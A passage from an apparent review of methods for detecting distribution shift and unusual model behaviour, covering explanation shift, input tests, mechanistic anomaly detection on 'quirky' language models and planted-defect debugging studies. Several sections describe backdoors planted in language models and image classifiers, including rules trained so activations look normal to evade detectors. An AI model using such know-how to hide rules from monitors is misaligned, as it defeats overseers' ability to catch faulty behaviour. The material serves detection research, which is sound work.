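The same shift would make a decision tree fail. A tree can only split within the range of its training data, so it would treat every $x_1$ above 1 and every $x_2$ below 1 as about 1. It would predict about 2 for every new input, which is no better than always guessing the average. Its attributions would also move, to about +0.5 and −0.5, and the detector would again score close to 1. The detector therefore gives the same alarm for both models, although only the linear model has rule coverage for the new data.

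The 2022 version by Mougan and colleagues presented explanation shift as an indicator of falling accuracy. The 2025 paper drops this claim and says that the method cannot predict a loss of performance. The method also cannot detect concept shift, because it uses no labels.

### When only the correlation changes

In another of their examples, two features are independent in training and correlated in the new data, while each feature keeps the same distribution. A test that checks one feature at a time cannot detect this change. Mougan and colleagues argue that Shapley values can detect it, even for a linear model $f = ax_1 + bx_2$. Whether that is true depends on which definition of Shapley values they use.

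Chen and colleagues' formula for linear models implies that, with interventional values, the score of $x_1$ is $a(x_1 - \mu_1)$, where $\mu_1$ is the average of $x_1$. The correlation does not appear in the formula, so the distribution of each score stays the same. The two scores become correlated, and a flexible detector could pick that up. But these scores are rescaled inputs, so the same detector would do equally well on the inputs themselves.

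With conditional values, knowing $x_1$ also says something about $x_2$. Write $u_1$ and $u_2$ for the features' distances from their averages, and suppose they have equal variance and correlation $\rho$. The score of $x_1$ is then

$$\phi_1 = a u_1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\,(b u_1 - a u_2).$$

If $a = b = 1$ and an input has $x_1$ one unit above average and $x_2$ one unit below, the interventional scores are 1 and −1. With $\rho = 0.5$, the conditional scores are 1.5 and −1.5. The change in correlation alters the distribution of each conditional score. Sarpong and Commey note that the two definitions agree only when the features are independent.

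Neither the training data nor the new data can serve as the reference for both examples. The training data contain no correlation, so the conditional scores reflect the correlation in the new data only if the developer computes the expected values from the new data. But doing this in the previous example hides the exchange of ranges. The new average of $x_1$ is 1.5, so its attributions run from −0.5 to 0.5, just as in training.

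The experiments in a 2023 version by Mougan and colleagues use conditional values for linear models and a related approximation for trees. The 2025 paper compares the two definitions on four prediction tasks with US census data and finds detector scores that agree to about six decimal places. This agreement offers only limited reassurance because both the model and the detector were linear. The values under both definitions are then linear functions of the inputs, so a linear detector can draw much the same boundary with either.

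Explanations are more useful when the model combines features. Suppose $f = x_1 x_2$, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1. With the training data as reference, each feature has a Shapley value of $x_1 x_2 / 2$. The average of $x_1 x_2$ equals the correlation between the features, so if that correlation changes from 0 in training to $\rho$ in the new data, the mean Shapley values move from 0 to $\rho/2$. Mougan and colleagues tested this with boosted trees and a correlation of 0.2. With 50,000 samples from each distribution, a test on single features found no difference, while the same test on the Shapley values found very strong evidence of one.

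### What the experiments measured

To compare the methods more systematically, Mougan and colleagues trained boosted trees on the target $x_1 x_2 + x_3$ and raised the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in steps from 0 to 1. They then measured how closely each method's output followed the correlation, on a scale where 1 means a perfectly linear relationship.

They repeated this with a real shift in US income data. The training data included only white people, and the new data contained a growing share of people from another ethnic group. Ethnicity was not one of the model's features. The last two columns show how closely each method followed that share.

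| Method | Correlation change | Unseen group, logistic regression | Unseen group, boosted trees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation shift detector | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Distance between prediction distributions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Classifier on predictions | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Classifier on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Test on each input feature | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ranking of features by importance | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

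The explanation shift detector is the only method that clearly beats its weakest rivals in all three columns, but the distance between prediction distributions comes close and doesn't require Shapley values. For the unseen group, a plain test on each feature does at least as well as the detector.

The 0.18 for the classifier on inputs probably understates what such a classifier can do. The explanation shift detector was a logistic regression. If the classifier on inputs was one too, it could not have detected the change, because the average of a weighted sum of the features doesn't depend on their correlation. The Shapley values already included the product of the features, which a more flexible classifier could have learned from the inputs.

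It is also easy to score well on this measure. A method whose output rises steadily from 0.50 to 0.51 would get a perfect 1, even though that output would be useless for a batch of ordinary size. The figures do not include a false alarm rate.

On another set of income data with an unseen group, Mougan and colleagues combined seven types of model with six types of detector and got modest AUROCs, from about 0.52 to 0.63. Even the best combination rated a random new explanation as more likely to be new than a random held-out one only about 63% of the time. Scores like these can be solid evidence that a large batch has changed, but they are too low to justify flagging individual people.

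The scores also depended on the model. Decision trees only one or two levels deep showed almost no explanation shift, and more complex models showed more. This is desirable, since a very simple tree does not use most of what changed. A test on the inputs would give the same result for every model.

In their largest test, they trained boosted trees on Californian data from 2014 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied the model to 2018 data from several states and Puerto Rico. California's 2018 score was the closest to the score for held-out 2014 data, and Puerto Rico's was the farthest from it. The detector's weights suggested that place of birth was the main reason for Puerto Rico's score. That is plausible, though comparing the two populations' places of birth would also have revealed the difference. The scores do not show whether the model made more mistakes in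 Puerto Rico.

### Tests on the inputs

The established alternative is a two-sample test, which checks whether two batches come from the same distribution. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tried several such tests on small images, with simulated changes such as added noise, rotation and missing classes. A common one, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares one feature at a time. It computes the share of values below each possible threshold in both batches and takes the largest difference between the two shares. With $K$ features, the researchers raised an alarm only if at least one feature's p-value was below $0.05/K$, to limit false alarms from testing many features.

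The next table shows the share of simulated shifts that they detected, by the number of new images.

| What they compared | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Class probabilities from an image classifier | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Old and new images, with a classifier trained to separate them | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Comparing the class probabilities worked best at every sample size. This supports the idea behind explanation shift of using the model to compare old and new data. It also suggests trying the predictions first, since explanations take more computation. The classifier trained to separate old from new images did worst with small samples. The explanation shift detector has the same design, so it may also need large batches, although a table with ten columns is easier to learn from than an image.

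Tests on the inputs also detect harmless changes. Rabanser and colleagues split a collection of object photographs by camera angle, with one half-turn for training and the other for testing. The test detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. They even found a harmless shift between the official training and test sets of the MNIST digits, where the 6s in the training set lean slightly to the right.

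### Rankings of features in commercial tools

Companies already monitor attributions in deployed models, but in a simpler way. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2021), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, describe a service that ranks the features by their attribution scores in the training data and again in recent data, and compares the rankings. If $f_i$ is the feature in position $i$ of the training ranking, $f'_i$ the feature in position $i$ of the new ranking, and $a(f)$ the score of a feature in the training data, the measure is

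$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_i a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}.$$

The measure equals 1 if the ranking is unchanged, and the service raises an alarm if it falls below 0.9. Suppose three features have training scores of 4, 3 and 1. If the top two swap places, the measure falls only to 0.94, so there is no alarm. If the whole order reverses, it falls to 0.77 and the service raises an alarm.

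The measure uses the order of the new scores but ignores their size. In the example with exchanged ranges, the mean absolute attribution of each feature rises from 0.25 to 1. The two features have equal training scores, so the measure stays at 1 whichever feature ranks first. The explanation shift detector, which uses the full distribution, separates the two batches perfectly. Mougan and colleagues found a similar weakness on real data, where the ranking measure often stopped responding once the unseen group made up more than 20% to 40% of the new data. Nigenda and colleagues present attribution changes as a possible early sign of falling accuracy, but their case study tests an alarm for bias instead.

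In a more recent evaluation, changes in feature rankings did not always match losses of performance. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added noise to the inputs of random forests and boosted trees on five datasets, and compared the features with the highest mean absolute Shapley values before and after. On artificial data, noise lowered a random forest's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.85, but the top five features and their order stayed the same. On a survey of household spending, a different kind of noise barely changed the AUROC (from 0.870 to 0.866), but only one of the top three features kept its position.

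They also altered age and race in a dataset of criminal defendants. The model's accuracy fell by about four percentage points. Its false positive rate, the share of actual negatives that it wrongly labels positive, rose from 38% to 70% for the protected group and from 10% to 36% for the other group. The Shapley rankings remained largely stable, and age was not among the top five features before or after, so an auditor who looked only at these rankings would have approved the model.

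Zafar and colleagues conclude that local explanations are not enough to detect a shift. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because they compared rankings of averages and did not train a detector on the full explanations. They propose instead fitting a small decision tree to the model's predictions, refitting it on the new data, and checking whether its top features change. Combined with other tests, this raised an alarm in every case. But they acknowledge that they did not try it on data without a shift, so these results don't show how often the system would raise a false alarm. Small decision trees can change a lot from one sample to the next, which could cause false alarms.

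### After an alarm

Once developers know that something has changed, they need to find out what. In supply-chain forecasting, *DriftGuard* (2026) uses changes in Shapley values to look for the cause and guide repairs.

*ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) explains a change in the average prediction by changes in the make-up of the data. The method takes a decision tree and records, for each split, the share of inputs that go each way in the old and the new data. It replaces the old shares with the new ones in every combination, and uses Shapley values to divide the change in the average prediction among the splits. For a model of breast cancer, the predicted rate of malignancy was 25 percentage points lower in later cases than in cases from January 1989. A single split explained most of the drop, because more of the later cases had low values for one feature of the cell nuclei.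 Such an explanation is easier to act on than a list of shifted attributions, but the method starts from the average prediction, which does not change when ranges are exchanged as in the example above.

None of these methods shows whether the change does harm. To find that out, a developer needs some labels. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs that a classifier most confidently identifies as new and measuring the model's accuracy on those. In their experiments, this approximated accuracy on the new data well, with labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. The same approach should work with an explanation shift detector, which would pick out the inputs that the model now treats most differently.

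## Can we detect that a model answered for an unusual reason?

A model can reach an ordinary answer to an ordinary input by a rule it hardly ever uses. Dreyer and colleagues' comparison with typical explanations comes close to testing for this, but most detectors described so far look for unusual inputs or changed batches. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead flags an output if the model produced it in a different way than it does on a trusted set of examples, where developers are confident that the model behaves normally.

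### A diamond in a vault

Paul Christiano proposed the idea in 2022 at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on AI safety. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates it with a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting information that a model has computed but does not output.) Cameras film the vault, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. In every trusted case, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. On a new input, the model predicts the same pictures, but this time because a robber will replace the diamond with a fake between two frames.

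A model can process an input in an unusual way even if nothing looks unusual, and it can process a very unusual input in its normal way. The switch model described earlier outputs $x_1$ when a switch is off and $x_2$ when it is on. Suppose the switch is off in every trusted example. An output of 1.3 is ordinary whether it comes from $x_1$ or $x_2$, but it has the normal reason only if it comes from $x_1$. An input with the switch off and $x_1 = 6$ is extremely unusual, yet the model handles it as it always does. It is easy to see when the switch is on in this toy case, but in a neural network the equivalent may be a small detail of the input or a condition that arises only inside the network.

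The detector only has to test whether the explanation that fits the trusted cases also fits the new one. Nobody has to understand that explanation. A model that predicts camera images, for example, may simulate light and matter in a way that no person could follow. ARC admitted in 2022 that it had no adequate definition of such an explanation. The experiments since then have used statistical stand-ins, such as how far a network's activations are from their usual range.

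Like Dreyer and colleagues' method, this one treats a bad rule, such as telling 3s from 8s by colour, as normal if the model also uses it on the trusted set. Such detectors can only catch rules that the model uses on new data but not on trusted data.

### Tests on "quirky" language models

To measure how well a detector works, researchers need models for which they know how each answer was produced. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built such models by training each one to answer truthfully when the question contains the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contains the name Bob. In addition problems with Bob's name, for example, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it agrees that 12 + 14 = 36. When a question with Bob's name asks whether one sentence contradicts another, the model's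 answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word like "not" or "never". This second faulty rule often gives the right answer, so researchers can't tell from the output alone which rule the model used.

The researchers trained eight language models on twelve sets of questions, which gave 96 quirky models. Their detector never saw a question with Bob in it before the test:

1. At each layer of the network, train a probe on Alice's easy questions. A probe is a simple linear function that predicts the model's answer from that layer's activations.
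2. Describe each question by the list of all the probes' outputs.
3. Fit a multidimensional bell curve to these lists. Alice's easy questions serve as the trusted set.
4. Score a new question by its Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the curve.

In the test, the detector had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's. Both kinds were harder than anything in the trusted set, so flagging every hard question would have failed. The average AUROC was 0.95.

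EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind the experiment, later pointed out that a detector could score perfectly on this test by noticing that the word "Alice" was missing. The group therefore made a harder version with sixteen Alice-type names, which call for truthful answers, and sixteen Bob-type names, which call for the faulty rule. The trusted set used only four of the Alice-type names, and the test used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-type names. On Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, the best average AUROC for detectors that judge one question at a time fell to 0.87. A detector that could compare a whole unlabelled batch of test questions with the trusted set reached 0.94.

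To see why a batch helps, suppose a layer has 1,000 activations, which vary independently with variance 1 on trusted data, and Bob's rule shifts one of them by 3. A normal question's squared distance from the trusted average is about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. The shift adds about 9 to this, so the AUROC is only about 0.56. But in a large batch where half the questions are Bob's, the variance of that activation is 3.25 instead of 1, which a detector can use to find it. Measuring distance only along that activation then gives an AUROC of 0.97.

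The advantage depends on having many anomalies of the same kind. These experiments meet that condition because Bob has one rule per dataset. If every anomaly in a batch were different, the batch would probably help much less. A developer who needs to stop the first bad output also can't wait for a batch.

### Weaker results on a second model

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) extended the tests to Llama 3.1 8B, which is slightly larger and more capable than Mistral 7B. It also compared detectors that use activations with detectors that use attributions. An attribution here is an estimate of how much the final answer would change if the output of one attention head (a part of the network that moves information between words) were replaced with its average. This is feature attribution applied to internal components instead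 of input features.

The table shows AUROCs averaged over the datasets. "Probe shift" is a variant of attribution that measures the effect on a probe instead of on the final answer.

| What the detector uses | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations, one question at a time | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Attributions, one question at a time | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Probe shift, one question at a time | 0.85 | 0.74 |
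| Activations, whole batch | 0.94 | 0.79 |

Attributions did not improve on activations for either model, though they did carry some information of their own. Across datasets and layers, the scores of an attribution detector and an activation detector had a correlation of 0.60, while those of different activation detectors had correlations of 0.97 or more. In a few cases, attributions did somewhat better than chance where activations did not. But simple combinations of the two did not help. In EleutherAI's tests on Mistral, the best activation detector scored 0.87, and adding attributions lowered this to 0.85.

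Detection also varied widely between tasks. On arithmetic, nearly all the detectors worked on both models. On questions about whether a city's population exceeds a given number, the detectors averaged 0.91 on Mistral but 0.49, no better than chance, on Llama. Part of the reason is that Llama followed Bob's rules less strongly. But it had learned his rule for the population questions; Johnston and colleagues excluded datasets on which a model had not learned the rules at all. EleutherAI concluded that a model can behave anomalously in ways that matter in practice and that these methods do not reliably detect, and it gave the work a lower priority. Two models are too few to tell whether detection generally gets harder as models improve.

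The detectors did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer as on those where they differ. For Mistral, the activation detector in the first row of the table scored 0.84 when the answers agreed and 0.81 when they did not. Detection therefore does not depend on the answer being wrong, which is encouraging because the method is meant to work on correct answers too. However, a detector that had learned to recognize only the type of name, not the rule, would give the same result.

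### Comparing losses instead of activations

Detectors that use activations can also be evaded, because someone who plants a hidden rule in a model can train the model so that its activations look normal when it follows that rule. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) proposes a detector that instead tests whether the model's answer to a new input depends on the same parameters as its answers on the trusted set. If two answers rely on the same mechanism, a small change to the parameters should make both better or both worse.

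1. Split the trusted examples into a sampling set and a reference set.
2. Start from the trained parameters and take many small, partly random steps. The sampling set and a pull back towards the starting point keep the model close to its original behaviour.
3. After each step, record the model's loss on every reference example and on the new input. The correct label of the new input is unknown, so the loss measures how far the model has moved from its own original prediction.
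4. Compute the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each reference example, and average these correlations. Flag the input if the result is low.

Writing $w$ for the parameters, $D_T$ for the reference set, $\ell$ for the loss and $\hat{y}$ for the original prediction on the new input $x$, the score is

$$\text{Det}(x) = \frac{1}{|D_T|}\sum_{z \in D_T} \text{Corr}_w\bigl(\ell(z; w),\ \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\bigr).$$

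With one reference example and only four steps, the losses might look like this:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Correlation with reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference example | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
| Input A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Input B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |

The losses on input A rise and fall with those on the reference example, so the model probably handles both the same way. The losses on input B do not, so the detector would flag it. For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues also use variants that average the correlations within each class and keep the highest average, because a normal picture of a horse only needs to resemble other pictures of horses.

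### Why an unusual rule should stand out

To support the method, Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden rule that does not harm ordinary performance must depend mainly on flat directions, which are changes to the parameters that barely affect the loss on trusted data. If the rule depended on sharp directions, where small changes affect that loss a lot, planting it would have damaged the model's ordinary answers.

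Near the trained parameters, the covariance between the losses on two examples is approximately

$$\text{Cov}\bigl(\ell(z),\ \ell(x)\bigr) \approx \nabla \ell(z)^\top (\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(x),$$

where $H$ measures how sharply the trusted loss curves, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how far the steps range. Apart from its sign, this is an influence function with an extra term, $\gamma I$, that keeps the matrix invertible. A direction with curvature $\lambda$ gets the weight $1/(\beta\lambda + \gamma)$, so flat directions count most.

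Suppose a model has two parameters, one in a sharp direction with curvature 9 and one in a flat direction with curvature 0, and $\beta = \gamma = 1$. The weights are then 0.1 and 1. The trusted example has gradient (1, 0), so its loss depends only on the first parameter.

- A new input with gradient (1, 0) has a correlation of 1 with the trusted example.
- One with gradient (0, 1) has a correlation of 0.
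- One with gradient (1, 1), which depends equally on both parameters, has a correlation of only $0.1/\sqrt{0.1 \times 1.1} \approx 0.30$.

The third input would still stand out, because the flat direction dominates the changes in its loss.

A small digit classifier with a planted rule behaved as predicted. For normal images, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared gradient. For images that triggered the planted rule, it took 1,605 directions, most of them flat. Keenan and colleagues derived a quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to succeed, and here it was only 1.15. They note that the approximation is not strictly valid for real networks.

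The argument applies best to rules that someone hid on purpose. It should also apply to a rule the model learned by itself but rarely uses, like the second branch of the switch model, provided the trusted set does not depend on that rule. It does not apply to the classifier that relies on colour for nearly every digit, because changing how it processes colour would greatly affect the trusted loss.

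### What functional attribution detects

Most of the tests used backdoors, rules that someone has planted in a model so that a particular signal in the input, the trigger, produces a particular output. For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues used a measure called the defense effectiveness rating,

$$\text{DER} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\max(0, \Delta_{\text{attack}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{accuracy}}) + 1\bigr),$$

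where $\Delta_{\text{attack}}$ is the fall in the trigger's success rate and $\Delta_{\text{accuracy}}$ is the fall in accuracy on ordinary images. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the success rate from 100% to 5% and accuracy from 93% to 90% scores 0.96.

The method's best single-image version had an average rating of 0.93 across seven types of trigger and four image collections, against 0.83 for the best of seven other defences. A version that uses the whole batch averaged 0.97. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers set each detector's threshold to get the best rating, which a developer could not do without knowing which images contained the trigger. The method's lead over the other defences was also much smaller when only 0.1% of the training images carried the trigger, at 0.63 against 0.59.

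Keenan and colleagues compared the method on language models with four detectors that use activations. The figures are AUROCs on Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google.

| Planted rule | Functional attribution | Best activation detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responds to a fixed marker in the text | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Responds to a fact that the model must infer from the text | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Trained so that activations look normal | 1.00 | 0.91 |

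The second row is the most relevant to natural anomalies, which rarely come with a fixed marker. The third row confirms that hiding a rule from one kind of detector does not hide it from another. But nobody in this test tried to hide the rule from functional attribution itself, as an attacker who knew of the method might.

Keenan and colleagues also tried a quirky model that checks addition, with only Alice's problems in the trusted set. The batch version separated Bob's problems from Alice's perfectly. Johnston and colleagues had already reached an AUROC of 1.00 on addition with detectors that use activations, even though their test problems were harder than the trusted ones. Keenan and colleagues used problems of equal difficulty, so their result does not show an advantage over those detectors. The population questions, on which every detector failed for Llama, would be a better test.

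Preliminary results on out-of-distribution images were mixed. The next table gives AUROCs for two image classifiers on unfamiliar images that were either similar to the training images or very different from them.

| Method | CIFAR-10, similar | CIFAR-10, different | CIFAR-100, similar | CIFAR-100, different |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functional attribution, one image | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
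| Functional attribution, batch | 0.852 | 0.939 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
| Confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |

On similar images, the classifier's plain confidence did better than either version of the method, while the batch version did best on very different images. A detector of unusual processes won't necessarily be good at this task, because a network may well process an unfamiliar picture in its usual way. For a developer who wants to find unfamiliar inputs, nearest neighbours work about as well and take far less computation.

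Speed is a serious limitation of functional attribution. It took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, while the activation detectors took about a tenth of a second on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector first and using functional attribution only for doubtful cases.

The trusted set can be small. With 50 trusted images, one version still had an AUROC of 0.99. But developers have to trust the process behind these examples as well as the answers. When 5% of the trusted images secretly contained the same trigger as the test images, that version's AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878. A developer who did not know about a natural flaw, such as the source tag on horse pictures, could easily include affected examples in the trusted set.

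### Tracing a single answer

An alarm from these detectors comes without a reason that a person can read. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such reasons in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. Their tool is the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps by which a model gets from one prompt to one answer. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains the method in detail:

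1. Train a replacement for parts of the network. The replacement has 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time. Many of them stand for something a person can recognise, such as "Texas" or "capital city".
2. For the prompt in question, copy the original model's attention patterns and add correction terms for whatever the replacement gets wrong.
3. Compute how strongly each active feature affects the others and the answer. Features are the nodes of the graph, and effects are the links between them.
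4. Remove the unimportant nodes and group the rest by meaning, by hand.
5. Test the result on the original model by suppressing or boosting a group of features and checking whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could have memorised the answer, Austin, from a similar sentence or worked out the state first. The graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" and a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Unlike a search for matching training text, this experiment provides evidence of rule coverage, because a model that combines two facts can probably also answer for combinations that its training data did not contain.

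Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The replacement may also reach the same answer differently from the original, so the fifth step is necessary. In May 2025, Anthropic released tools for applying the method to other models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*), so outside researchers can now draw such graphs too.

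### When a familiar name leads to an invented answer

Attribution graphs also suggest how a language model comes to invent facts. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku replied that it could find no record of such a person. For Michael Jordan, it answered "basketball". The graphs point to the following mechanism:

1. Any question from a user activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them.
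2. A famous name activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features.
3. With the apology suppressed, the model gives the most plausible answer it can produce.

When the researchers boosted the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

The second step can go wrong by itself. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Several "known entity" and "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. The model evidently recognised Karpathy's name, which suppressed the apology even though the model could not name one of his papers. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

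These features estimate whether the training data covered the person, but we need to know whether it covered the question. The estimate is usually good because data that covers the person usually covers the question too. It fails when the person is famous enough for the model to recognise but the model has not learned their work in detail. A detector of unusual processes might miss this failure, since the same features also suppress the apology when the answer is correct. Their weaker activation is a possible clue, but one example is not enough to tell whether it is reliable.

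Boosting the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model apologise on the Jordan question, although the graph suggests it should have. Many of the interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so Lindsey and colleagues think they have found only part of the mechanism.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in smaller models, with a more systematic test. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations down into a small number of active features, and looked for features that were active for one group but not the other. The score of a feature for known entities was

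$$s = (\text{share of known entities that activate it}) - (\text{share of unknown entities that activate it}).$$

To find general features, they took each feature's lowest score across the four entity types and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. They did the same for unknown entities.

The "unknown" feature affected the model's behaviour. On 100 questions about unknown entities, boosting it made the smaller model decline almost every time, and removing its direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Boosting the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. Boosting the "unknown" feature also reduced how strongly later parts of the network attended to the name, which is how they retrieve facts about it. The features came from a version of the model that had not yet been trained as a chat assistant, so such training seems to reuse a signal the model already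 had.

Whether a model recognises a name is not enough to predict its errors, so Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that separates right from wrong answers before the model gives them. The best one in Gemma 2B was active in ordinary text about unknown or undisclosed facts, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. Its AUROC was 0.73, well above chance, but a monitor that relied on it would miss many wrong answers or raise many false alarms.

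Two papers differ on whether specific features mark invented answers. *HalluSAE* (2026) links individual features to particular kinds of error, such as a wrong number or one entity in place of another. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found features for refusing, including ones for hedging, apology and polite phrasing, but none that marks an invented answer. This fits the idea that a model invents an answer when its default refusal fails. If so, a monitor would have to detect that the signs of refusal are missing, which it could do only with other evidence that the model should have declined.

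## Do explanations expose defects that researchers planted?

Researchers plant a defect in a model, confirm that the model has it, and test whether explanations reveal it. This measures how often explanations miss a defect, which published cases like the horse tag can't show. They also train a sound model for comparison, to measure how often explanations point to a defect that isn't there. The snow behind the wolves was an early planted defect, but that study had no sound classifier for comparison.

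### Bugs in the data, the model and the input

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, divide bugs into three classes:

- **Data contamination** is a fault in the training data, such as a spurious feature or wrong labels.
- **Model contamination** is a fault in the parameters, for example when a programming error resets some of them.
- **Test-time contamination** is a fault in the input, such as an image of a kind that the model never trained on.

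For the spurious feature, the researchers trained a small network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird pasted onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the animal paired with them in training, so it had learned the backgrounds. The researchers computed heatmaps with 15 attribution methods and compared them with a reference that marked only the background, weighted by the network's heatmap for the background alone. They measured the match with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated noise. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98.

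That is good evidence that attributions can mark a spurious background, but the scores depend on the reference. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against a reference that marked the whole background evenly, while two variants of the gradient scored below 0.08. One of those two had the top score against the first reference, 0.98.

Attributions did not help find wrong labels. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared an image's heatmap from a network trained with its correct label to the heatmap from a network trained with the wrong one. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99. This is not surprising, since a heatmap shows where the evidence is, and a network trained to label a certain dog as a bird still has to use evidence from the dog. Influence functions did better in a small trial. When the researchers ranked training examples by their influence on their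 own loss, they had to check 11% of the training set on average to reach a mislabelled example, compared with about half in a random order.

To create model contamination, researchers reset the layers of a trained network to random values one by one, starting from the output. The heatmaps from some methods hardly changed, including guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals on the backward pass) and some variants of layer-wise relevance propagation. A heatmap that stays the same when the upper layers are random can't show what those layers learned.

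### Heatmaps of clothes from a network that never saw any

The test-time experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. The researchers computed heatmaps for these pictures using one network trained on Fashion-MNIST and three trained on other images.

| Other network's training data | Visual similarity of gradient heatmaps | Rank correlation of pixel scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
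| Handwritten digits | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| Birds and dogs | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| ImageNet | 0.57 | −0.002 |

For most methods, the heatmaps looked fairly similar although the networks ranked the pixels in completely unrelated orders. Guided backpropagation was one exception; its rank correlation with the digit network was 0.51. A heatmap that follows the outline of a shoe therefore doesn't show that the network has learned anything about shoes.

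However, this experiment compares different models on the same input. A developer usually has one model and wants to know whether a new input is unfamiliar to it, so they need to compare familiar and unfamiliar inputs on that model. The OOD detectors described earlier do this, and some of them work well. The experiment is therefore a reason to be cautious about judging heatmaps by eye, but it doesn't show that attributions contain no sign of unfamiliar inputs.

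### What quality testers noticed

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, most with some machine learning experience, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs with the predicted breeds and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready for sale. One model was sound. The others had a reset top layer, were trained on random labels or on pictures with a spurious background for each breed, or were tested on breeds missing from their training data.

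The testers firmly rejected the models with a reset layer or random labels, but they said they did so because the predicted breeds were wrong, and they rarely cited the heatmaps. They also rejected the model given unknown breeds because of its predictions.

The model with spurious backgrounds is the more interesting case. Its test pictures had the same backgrounds as its training pictures, so its predictions presumably looked fine. The table shows the average ratings.

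| Heatmap shown | Sound model | Model that relies on backgrounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies) | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With the first two methods, ratings fell by more than 1.5 points, and most testers said the heatmap did not mark what they expected. So these heatmaps helped, although some testers still recommended the model. With integrated gradients (expected gradients with a single reference image, here black), the defective model scored slightly higher than the sound one. The researchers add that their testers knew what the breeds look like. People who can't check the predictions themselves may pay more attention to the heatmaps.

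### Defects that nobody has mentioned

In the background experiment, the researchers knew which defect to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help someone who doesn't know this. They trained networks to estimate age group from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. In each task, they added one of three signals to one class's training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

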